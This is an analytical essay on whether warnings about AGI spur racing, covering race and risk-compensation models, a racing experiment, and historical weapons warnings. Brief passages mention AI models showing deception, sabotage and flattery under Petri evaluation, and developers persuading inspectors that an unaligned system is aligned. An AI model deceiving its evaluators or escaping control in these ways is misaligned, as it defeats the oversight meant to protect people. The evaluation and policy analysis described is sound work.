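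Racing breaks down at high risk because a firm that is alone in front will want to slow down. While two firms are level, one achieves nothing by pausing if the other is determined to race, since the other will still advance the frontier. But once the racer is ahead, its own speed determines the danger, and if the danger is great enough, it will want to wait for safety to catch up. The other firm can foresee this, so it can pause and fall behind, knowing that the leader will also slow down to avoid disaster.

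Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. Waiting would not delay deployment, so *D* cancels, as *L* did in the last row of the table. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, holding back changes how far the frontier moves and how the rival behaves, so the hazard affects the decision. Tan's winner also takes everything, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no final prize to win, and each earns more as it advances and less as its rival advances. If a warning convinces a listener that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, it moves them towards Tan's assumptions, under which the size of the danger no longer deters racing.

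Which model fits better probably depends on the stage of the race. Years before AGI, rivals can watch one another's products and data centres and adjust, and a pause is easy to reverse. In the last weeks before a deployment that might decide the race, they may have no time to adjust or reverse a pause. Tan concedes that a state would take more care if it could verify that its rival was far from deploying. He also thinks a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

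In the intermediate range, a warning could help firms coordinate as well as shift their estimates of risk. Each firm paces itself only if it expects the other to, so it matters that both have heard the warning and that each knows the other has. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create that sort of common knowledge. Pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay secret for a while before deployment, because a firm that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

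A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), looks more closely at what rivals must believe about each other. It opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

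In this model, a firm that stops developing the technology can't start again. The danger comes from further development, so it ends when development stops. When the risk is high relative to the gains, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out too slowly, in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

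Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. A warning can therefore convince both firms of the danger and still fail to stop the race, if each thinks the other wasn't convinced. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

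### A warning that attracts another racer

A listener who responds to a warning by trying to build AGI joins a race that others are already in. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom". In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and doom becomes more likely.

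In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. If other firms are racing, a catastrophe will affect a firm whether or not it takes part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to the case in which *L* drops out.

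The article presents the model as an explanation of why some AI executives warn about AGI while building it. They could be telling the truth about both the danger and their reasons. Their firms would like everyone to slow down, including themselves, but don't want to slow down alone, so they might sincerely support regulation. The model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. The explanation fits the behaviour, but so would simpler ones, such as executives being confident in their own company's methods.

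### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate two reasons racers might hurry. They may want the prize, or they may bear only part of the risk they create. Advertising the prize is dangerous if racers hurry mainly because they want it, but a warning that enlarged the prize would matter less if they hurry mainly because others share the risk.

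Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake, so each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. He calls this the hazard externality.

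The racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule serving their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

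Gan measures how much of the gap is due to the contest for the prize by removing the contest from the model and seeing how far the risk falls. The answer depends on whether he removes the contest before or after the hazard externality, because each force strengthens the other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does gives three times as much weight, relative to that harm, to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

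| Share of the gap in catastrophe probability that the contest explains | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

So the contest explains most of the gap in the more dangerous case and, on average, somewhat less than half in the other. Gan also varies the prize, which in the baseline makes up half of what the laboratories stand to gain. When he lowers that to a quarter and changes nothing else, the laboratories put only 8% of their computing power into research and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. When he raises it to three-quarters, research rises to its ceiling of 95% and the risk to 81%. Of all the results from these models, this comes closest to an estimate of what a warning might do by making the prize look bigger.

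A warning that persuaded only one of the three laboratories would reduce the risk much less than a common rule. If one laboratory slowed to the coordinated pace, the other two would cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a rule binding all three to that pace would achieve.

These calculations describe an imagined scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The contest therefore makes up whatever speed the rest of the model doesn't produce, and Gan says this largely determines the contest's share of the laboratories' incentive to hurry. He adjusted the contest's strength again for the 25%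 case, so the two columns don't show how laboratories would react if they learned that the risk was higher.

The method also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Finally, each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it, so laboratories cannot watch and respond to each other, which is how firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are able to hold back.

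### A race between paid participants

Equilibrium models assume that racers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race for money in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The participant who had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental currency.

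Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the participant had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. (The researchers added the 10% treatment later. Its participants seem to have played Unsafe more, but after the first round the differences between treatments were not statistically significant.)

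The opponent's last move predicted choices better. When two participants were level and one had just played Safe, that participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more later.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were higher for each step they were behind. But this association was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it was slightly reversed after rounds in which the participant had played Unsafe and the opponent Safe. The researchers turned to these exploratory analyses after their registered predictions had failed. They caution that the associations may not be causal, because a player's last move and current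 position both depend on everything that happened earlier in the game.

Judging by this experiment, a simple race with a known prize and known odds seems to be enough to make ordinary players match a rival's risky move. We can't infer from this what a cabinet or a board would do with months to deliberate, staff to advise it and something worse to fear than losing a small payment. The experiment also didn't test a warning about AGI. A setback fell only on the player who had taken the risks, whereas the catastrophe in a loss-of-control warning would fall on everyone. In Tan's model, a purely private loss is the kind that should restrain a racer, because it doesn't cancel, yet participants facing a 90% maximum played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%.

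## Claims of alignment progress as news that the prize can be captured

Someone who warns about loss of control denies that the builder of an AGI could direct it. Reports of progress on alignment give listeners who heard that warning a reason to think the builder could. In the one-actor example, such reports raise *q*, the chance of control, which the warning had lowered.

*Positive AI* (2023) defines alignment as making AI agents reliably pursue whatever goals their designers and users set. It compares this to an old problem in economics and law, that a person acting on another's behalf may not do what the other wants. Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for AI that respects human values, but a listener who hopes to win a race needs only the narrower kind. That kind could also serve bad goals. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which describes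 an attempt to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, concedes that people could use efficient alignment techniques to build capable systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression.

Even real progress on alignment can make a disaster more likely. Suppose the government in the one-actor example gains 100 if it builds AGI and keeps control, loses 100 if it builds AGI and loses control, and puts the chance of control at 0.4. It doesn't build, so it runs no risk of losing control. If researchers raise the chance of control to 0.7, the government builds and runs a 30% risk of doing so, even though the research worked and the government understood it correctly.

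This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer, or because people believe it has.

### How safety work can lower the chance of survival

The economist Philip Trammell examines the effect in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). He begins with Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. He then models an AI laboratory with no rivals.

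People outside the laboratory first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The laboratory then chooses how capable to make its AI and how widely to deploy it, which together are represented by *C*. The probability that everyone survives is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as *C* increases and rises as *S* increases. The laboratory values survival at *C* + *k* and a catastrophe at zero, so *k* is how much better it thinks a world without AI is than a catastrophe. It picks the *C* that maximises (*C* + *k*)e^(−*C*/*S*).

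A small increase in capability raises the value of surviving by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and cuts the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/*S*. The laboratory adds capability until these proportions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. The probability of survival is then e^(*k*/*S* − 1), which falls as safety work increases if *k* is positive. (If *S* is smaller than *k*, the laboratory adds no capability.)

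The figures below follow from these formulas if *k* is 1.

| Safety work, *S* | Capability the laboratory chooses, *C* | Chance of survival | Expected value to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 10, if *C* cannot exceed 3 | 3 | 0.74 | 2.96 |

If the laboratory left its AI unchanged when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78%. Instead it triples *C*, and the chance falls to 47%. The outcome is better by the laboratory's own standards, so tripling *C* isn't a mistake.

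Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. When carrots get cheaper, people buy more of them and may buy fewer potatoes. In his model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work lets the laboratory get more capability for each bit of survival it gives up, so it acts like a subsidy for capability.

The result depends on *k*. If the laboratory thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is zero and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without AI is even worse, *k* is negative and safety work improves the odds. Trammell considers a positive *k* more typical. A country in a race may have a lower *k*, because it expects that holding back would mean living under a rival's AI rather than in a world without AI. Such a country would take more risk at any given level of safety. With *S* at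 2, lowering *k* from 1 to 0 doubles the capability it chooses and cuts the chance of survival from 61% to 37%. But further safety work would then lower that chance by less, or not at all.

### The dangerous valley

In the bottom row of the table, there is a limit to how much anyone can gain from AI. Once the laboratory reaches that limit, it cannot convert more safety into more capability, so further safety work makes everyone safer. With *C* capped at 3, survival falls to 47% as *S* approaches 4, then climbs to 74% at *S* = 10 and 90% at *S* = 30.

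Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response, since that saves a few minutes at most.

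Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call risk compensation in AI "the dangerous valley problem". The name suits Trammell's curve, where danger peaks partway through, when AI is safe enough to tempt people but not safe enough to use. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment has commercial value as well as safety value. They recommend that governments and others who want to serve the public interest specifically support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

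Whether AI is in the valley depends on how much safety concerns are holding developers back. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which apparently gives more pleasure than alcohol but has far fewer users, presumably because it is so dangerous. If heroin were made as safe as alcohol, more people would probably use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. Writing in 2024, Trammell thought AI was not yet like heroin. The best systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear did little to hold developers back. He expected that to change if someone could build a system that could bring utopia but carried a large risk.

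People who warn about AGI also tend to describe it that way. A listener who believes them, and holds back only because control looks unlikely, would pursue AGI if control looked more likely. The more impressive the warning made AGI sound, the more any improvement in the chance of control will make that listener want to build it.

### Are developers holding back at all?

Several readers challenged the model in the comments below Trammell's essay. One doubted that developers were showing any "meaningful restraint", and argued that if they go as fast as they can until they succeed or everyone dies, they have no caution to give up, so safety work is "purely good in the straightforward way". Trammell largely accepted this as a description of 2024. He changed his introduction to say it wasn't obvious to him whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI.

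The objection seems right for a developer who would build AGI regardless, but it fails for one who has delayed or cancelled a system because it wouldn't reliably obey. Good news about alignment could reverse that decision. Bad news is useful for the same reason, since a developer who takes it seriously holds back. In the model, a laboratory with *S* below *k* doesn't build at all.

The same reader argued that even among restrained developers, the greatest danger would come from the one who expected the least risk and pressed ahead. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risk is, which makes such outliers rarer. Tests that reveal a system's dangers help in this way without making the system safer, and they might even slow its release, so Trammell's argument against raising *S* doesn't apply to them.

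Another reader objected that some uses of AI pose no existential threat, whereas in the model any capability above zero carries some risk. Trammell replied that he could define zero as the most capable AI that is still completely safe. He also tried a different survival formula, 1 − *C*²/*S*, in which small increases above zero add almost no risk. With *k* at zero, the laboratory again cancels out all the safety work, and the chance of survival stays at two-thirds.

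Another objection was that safety researchers and laboratory staff may want much the same things but disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trammell thought their preferences did differ, but said the logic would hold even if they didn't. Disagreement about the size of the risk changes little as long as it is proportional. Disagreement about how much additional safety work helps matters much more.

Despite his result, Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial. Researchers generally find that accidents fall when something is made safer. People also take time to respond, and the technology is less dangerous in the meantime.

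### When rivals share the breakthrough

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for speed or power. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which firms trade safety against performance. In a hypothetical example, a breakthrough lets every company align many of its AI systems at little cost. A few years later, the companies' deployed systems are as risky as before, because each firm has used the breakthrough to build something more powerful and stay ahead of its rivals.

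This happens when firms are somewhat careful and could still improve performance by taking more risk. Firms that are already pushing performance as far as they practically can would gain nothing from more risk, so a breakthrough makes them safer. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety. In one example, total safety rises only when alignment becomes cheap enough for firms to reach the limit of performance, and smaller improvements have no effect.

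In this model, a breakthrough can raise total risk only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The safety-performance model is therefore less alarming than Trammell's, although it includes competition and his doesn't.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, considers states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far less capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and close in capability, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for the lead. It takes less risk if it catches up, so the shared danger falls. The paper also finds that when states are not yet deploying the riskiest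 technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of efforts to make those technologies safer. AGI would be such a technology for any government that considers it too dangerous to deploy.

Better safety methods may also spread unevenly. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on an online forum, assumes that cautious laboratories adopt more outside standards than reckless ones. Careful developers run longer tests before releasing a model or using it in their own research, while careless ones release early and quickly put their coding tools to work. A new safety test could therefore slow careful developers and let careless ones pull ahead. This mechanism is almost the opposite of Trammell's, because the harm comes from developers who ignore the safety work rather than those who use it. It applies to safety measures that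 take extra time. If an alignment method also makes AI more useful, reckless laboratories have good reason to adopt it.

### How much of the gain survives

Gan models three racing laboratories and finds that real progress on safety reduces the danger even though the laboratories respond by speeding up. If each unit of safety work achieves 25% more, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% before the laboratories adjust. They then raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. When safety work is even more productive, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

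Devoting more resources to safety has a similar result. When the laboratories put a quarter of their computing power into safety, they use all the rest for capability research, and the risk still drops to about 54%. Laboratories under a common rule also speed up a little when safety work becomes more productive, but their risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Bad news about safety work can increase the risk. If safety work achieves a quarter less than the baseline, an extra month of waiting no longer adds enough safety to be worth the delay, so the laboratories in Gan's model put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk rises to 89%. Trammell's laboratory would stop if safety work achieved too little, but Gan's are already committed to a takeoff and choose only how fast to go. People who want alignment research to fail, in the hope that developers will then give up, are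 therefore assuming that developers can still be deterred.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives limited evidence of how people respond to lower risk. Players who faced a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 90%, so they don't seem to have compensated for the lower risk and were probably safer overall. The researchers also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Under strong selection, the model favours always playing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, and starting safe and then copying the opponent when it is 90%. The model matched participants' behaviour best when selection was very weak, meaning that people responded only loosely to the payoffs. But each person played under only one level of risk, so the experiment can't show how anyone reacts to news of progress.

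### Alignment as a way to win

Someone who cares only about winning can still conclude that alignment deserves much more money. On this view, no board, government or public would let anyone deploy a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. As AI improves, people will take that possibility more seriously and inspect each release more closely. Developers now rely heavily on human judgement to correct their systems, but this method will stop working once a system writes programs too long and complicated for any reviewer to follow. The first developer with a convincing solution could deploy while its rivals were still trying to get permission. Alignment would then decide the race, so a country that wanted to beat China would fund alignment research.

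This reasoning fits Aschenbrenner's hope for a "healthy lead", because alignment would help a country both gain the lead and use it. A government that spends heavily on alignment in order to win may still end up with safer AI than one that doesn't. But this reasoning turns a central part of the warning into an argument for racing. The claim that nobody can control AGI is a reason to stay out of the race, but once control is described as the scarce ingredient, people have a reason to enter and invest in obtaining it.

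The reasoning depends on outsiders being able to refuse an unsafe system and to recognise one. A government that builds AGI in secret doesn't have to persuade the public of anything. And if inspectors can't tell whether a system is aligned, a developer only has to convince them that it is, which may be easier than aligning it.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2026) claims that competition is already producing alignment. He argues that companies under pressure to release new models have strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work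 at Anthropic, said that Petri had given his team "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that engineers can try to improve step by step. He admitted that it was imperfect.

Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress. He adds that xAI was "a different story altogether". That exception weakens his case, since xAI competes in the same market. Competition may reward alignment when customers want dependable products, but it evidently doesn't produce it at every company. The companies that improved may also have done so in spite of the race.

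Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies discover what is safe by trial and correction and can rarely work it out beforehand. In Wildavsky's view, people who stop because the next step might be dangerous also give up the knowledge they need to manage the danger. Anyone who accepts this doesn't have to choose between speed and safety, because building AI is how people learn to control it. Wildavsky's advice suits harms that people can recover from, but if a first failure disempowered humanity, there would be nobody to learn from it. Rinehart recognises part of this difficulty, writing that nothing guarantees that the trend will continue when models become ten times as capable, and that the open question is whether alignment can keep up.

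### Progress people believe in

Leike titled one of his posts "Alignment is not solved: But it increasingly looks solvable". As Rinehart quotes him, he claimed solid evidence that developers can manage the misalignments they have found while they scale up. He also said the scale-up was "by no means finished". An engineer could read this as a careful report on current systems, but a minister or an investor may remember only that the problem looks solvable, and apply that to the far more powerful systems that the warnings are about.

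*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) disputes even the careful version. It argues that human values are too poorly specified to give AI a definite target, and that there are no general guarantees of hitting a target that someone does specify. It also argues that individually aligned systems would not necessarily be safe together, since rare failures can accumulate across a society and systems can change the preferences that people judge them by. These arguments might not persuade a government that is racing, because obedience to a single government is a narrower target than human values, and a government that accepts a 10% risk doesn't need a guarantee.

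In Trammell's model, the chance of survival depends heavily on whether the progress is real. In the first row of the table, *S* is 1 and the laboratory builds nothing. If safety work really doubles, the laboratory sets *C* at 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. If an exaggerated claim leads the laboratory to believe wrongly that safety work has doubled, it also sets *C* at 1, but the chance of survival is 37% because it takes the same extra risk without the extra safety.

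The error is worse when a laboratory overestimates how quickly safety work reduces risk. Suppose it thinks that safety rises with the square of *S*. When *S* is 4 and capability has no limit, it will choose a *C* of 15, believing that the chance of survival is 39% when it is actually 2%. But a laboratory that has already reached its capability limit will make the same choice whatever it is told. If *C* is capped at 3 and *S* is 10, the chance of survival is 74% even if the laboratory thinks *S* is 20.

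One of Trammell's readers concluded that when people think a safety project has achieved far more than it has, correcting them may be more valuable than the project was. The reader compared such projects to greenwashing. Trammell suggests favouring safety work that people underrate, though he notes that safety improvements can rarely be kept secret, because a laboratory has to know about a method to use it. He would also prefer work that improves the safety of systems already heading for release more than that of more powerful systems that developers are afraid to deploy. Finally, he suggests a policy that both improves safety and caps capability, so that nobody can use the improvement to pursue a more dangerous system.

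No one knows how strongly real investors and governments respond to claims about alignment. Trammell knew of no estimate of risk compensation for any existential risk, and he explained why it would be hard to measure. Safety research might make a laboratory confident enough to build a more dangerous system, but only years later, so a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a paper has little evidence that the paper had no effect.

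## What earlier weapons warnings did

Warnings about earlier weapons are easier to study because some of the people who heard them left records of what they heard and did. In the four cases compared here, some warnings described a weapon that its owner could control, and others described one that would also harm its owner. This is similar to the difference between hearing that AGI is powerful and hearing that nobody could control it.

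### Al-Qaeda and anthrax

An attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to an idea raises the risk. The standard example is a memo of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on germ weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He added that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very difficult to defend against, and that an attack might go undetected for days. He wanted to hire a specialist.

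The message became public through Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who bought two computers in Kabul after the American invasion. The *Journal* described the files on 31 December 2001, and the Associated Press relayed the story the same day in *Kabul computer revealed files by top al-Qaida officials* (2001). According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper paid a looter $1,100 and American officials confirmed that the files were authentic. Cullison published a longer extract in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to expect Americans to read the message, so it is better evidence than a boast to a journalist would be.

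He did not name the enemy, but in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant William Cohen, the American defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Someone allegedly found a photograph of this demonstration in Afghanistan. Journalists also wondered whether their reporting had played a part. Peter Klein, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, said in WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that the word "enemy" had given him chills because he had covered bioterrorism. But his best-known report, on how easily someone could start a smallpox epidemic, could not have prompted the message because it aired in October 2000, a year and a half later.

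Al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction. Bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, and the group had set up a committee to pursue them earlier in the decade. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) also attributes the programme to the group's longstanding ambition. Some members had trained in crude ways of making toxins, though perhaps not before 1999. The warnings seem to have helped al-Qaeda choose a method, the part of an adversary's search that Bostrom thought public worry would shorten, but they probably didn't give it the wish to kill on a vast scale.

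Some later writers claim more than al-Zawahiri did in his message. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states that American concern over bioterrorism "prompted" al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) uses the message to teach newcomers that al-Qaeda both learned of biological weapons and began pursuing them because of its enemies' warnings. Al-Zawahiri described only how the group became aware of the weapons. He was also trying to persuade a colleague to act, and the enemy's fear of these weapons was a good argument for acquiring them, however he had first heard of them.

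In May 1999 al-Zawahiri and Atif started a chemical and biological programme, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They sent a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, to look for supplies in Europe. He visited a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain, but couldn't obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccine to protect people handling it, and he complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

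Accounts differ on how far the programme got. The WMD Commission, an official American inquiry, found in *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* that it was "extensive, well-organized" and further along than intelligence analysts had believed. Some intelligence reports claimed that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of a dangerous agent, which the commissioners would not name, but they noted doubts about the reports' reliability. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, concluded that al-Qaeda had built a laboratory and acquired deadly strains, according to the Deccan Herald. None of these accounts reports a usable weapon.

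The claim that such weapons were simple to make had caught al-Zawahiri's attention, but it was largely false. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment than al-Qaeda, yet it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain. In 1993 it sprayed this strain from a Tokyo building in a liquid too thick to stay in the air. If Cohen was the enemy in the message, he helped to advertise a weapon that al-Qaeda couldn't make. He might have attracted less interest if he had described how hard the weapon was to make as vividly as he described the deaths it could cause.

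### The hydrogen bomb

Almost fifty years earlier, a group of American scientists had warned their own government against building the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met that October to consider an all-out effort to build it. The committee's chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. None of the eight members present endorsed the project. Six wrote that the United States should never produce such a bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

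A reader could also find reasons to build the weapon in the same document. The committee estimated a better than even chance of developing it within five years. It said the weapon would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, and that its power had no inherent limit because engineers could keep adding deuterium, a cheap fuel.

The committee also argued that the hydrogen bomb would be of little value to the United States. The majority wrote that the country could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had, and that an American project would not deter the Russians from starting their own. The majority also feared that owning a potential "weapon of genocide" would turn world opinion against the United States. The committee still supported other nuclear weapons work, and in the same report it asked for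 more work on battlefield atomic bombs and for studies of how to expand production of nuclear material. Officials who read the report therefore had a warning from experts sympathetic to nuclear weapons, along with reasons to think they could do without this one.

President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. By March, according to The New York Review of Books, he had secretly ordered an all-out effort.

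The committee's warning probably did not give Truman the idea of a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller had discussed one in early 1942, and History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* dates Truman's first knowledge of it to early October 1949, apparently some weeks before the committee reported. Truman had already announced on 23 September that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission was reviewing its whole programme because of that test, according to its memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

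*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that the Super became a major issue for American scientists only after the Soviet test, when some advisers proposed a crash programme. Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had supported research on it since early 1947 despite doubts, but turned against it after the test. Fermi also turned against it, but reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build it if the Soviet Union did. All of them had known for years how destructive it might be.

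The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued for racing to build the hydrogen bomb. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they were sure that the Soviets would not hesitate to pursue it, thought the United States should get it first, and feared that holding back would look like weakness. Truman had asked three officials to advise him. One opposed the bomb, one was undecided, and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it, sent Truman the Chiefs' recommendation without going through the other two. An Oxford University Press blog post reports that Truman had made up his mind before the three came to see him. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting ended after seven minutes. In a public statement that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he gave defence against "any possible aggressor" as his reason.

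So fear of a Soviet bomb, and pressure from people who shared that fear, explain the decision much better than the moral warning does. Truman would very probably have decided the same way if the committee had never met. There is one hint that the warning may have helped the bomb's supporters. The same blog describes how Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted the bomb, read the scientists' report aloud to the Joint Chiefs, adding his own comments. They then recommended development. Perhaps the scientists' description of unlimited power impressed them more than the moral objections did. But the Chiefs had enough reasons of their own, and the account isn't wholly reliable, since it misidentifies McMahon, a Democrat, as a Republican.

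Officials had already drawn opposite conclusions from the bomb's power during the war. In December 1944 a government committee on postwar policy advised that hydrogen bombs might let an enemy decide a war in a single day, before even declaring it, and recommended developing them. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, were then hoping the prospect of the same weapon would persuade President Roosevelt to seek international control, but they failed. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, explains in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that he came to think the 1949 committee had been right, but by then both countries had the bomb.

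### Renouncing biological weapons

The United States later gave up another weapon, partly to avoid drawing other countries' attention to it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued in 1969 that American research on germ warfare was pioneering a weapon that poor countries could copy. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, and had a lot to lose if others acquired one. Meselson made his case to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defence.

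Nixon gave a different explanation in public. He spoke of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics, which could also harm whoever caused them. Meselson's reasoning would have been awkward to announce, because a president who says he is giving up a weapon to keep others from noticing how cheap it is would be telling them that it is cheap.

Meselson's advice was only one influence on Nixon. American officers had long doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle, and the nuclear arsenal already deterred attack. Biological weapons were therefore easier to give up than the hydrogen bomb would have been.

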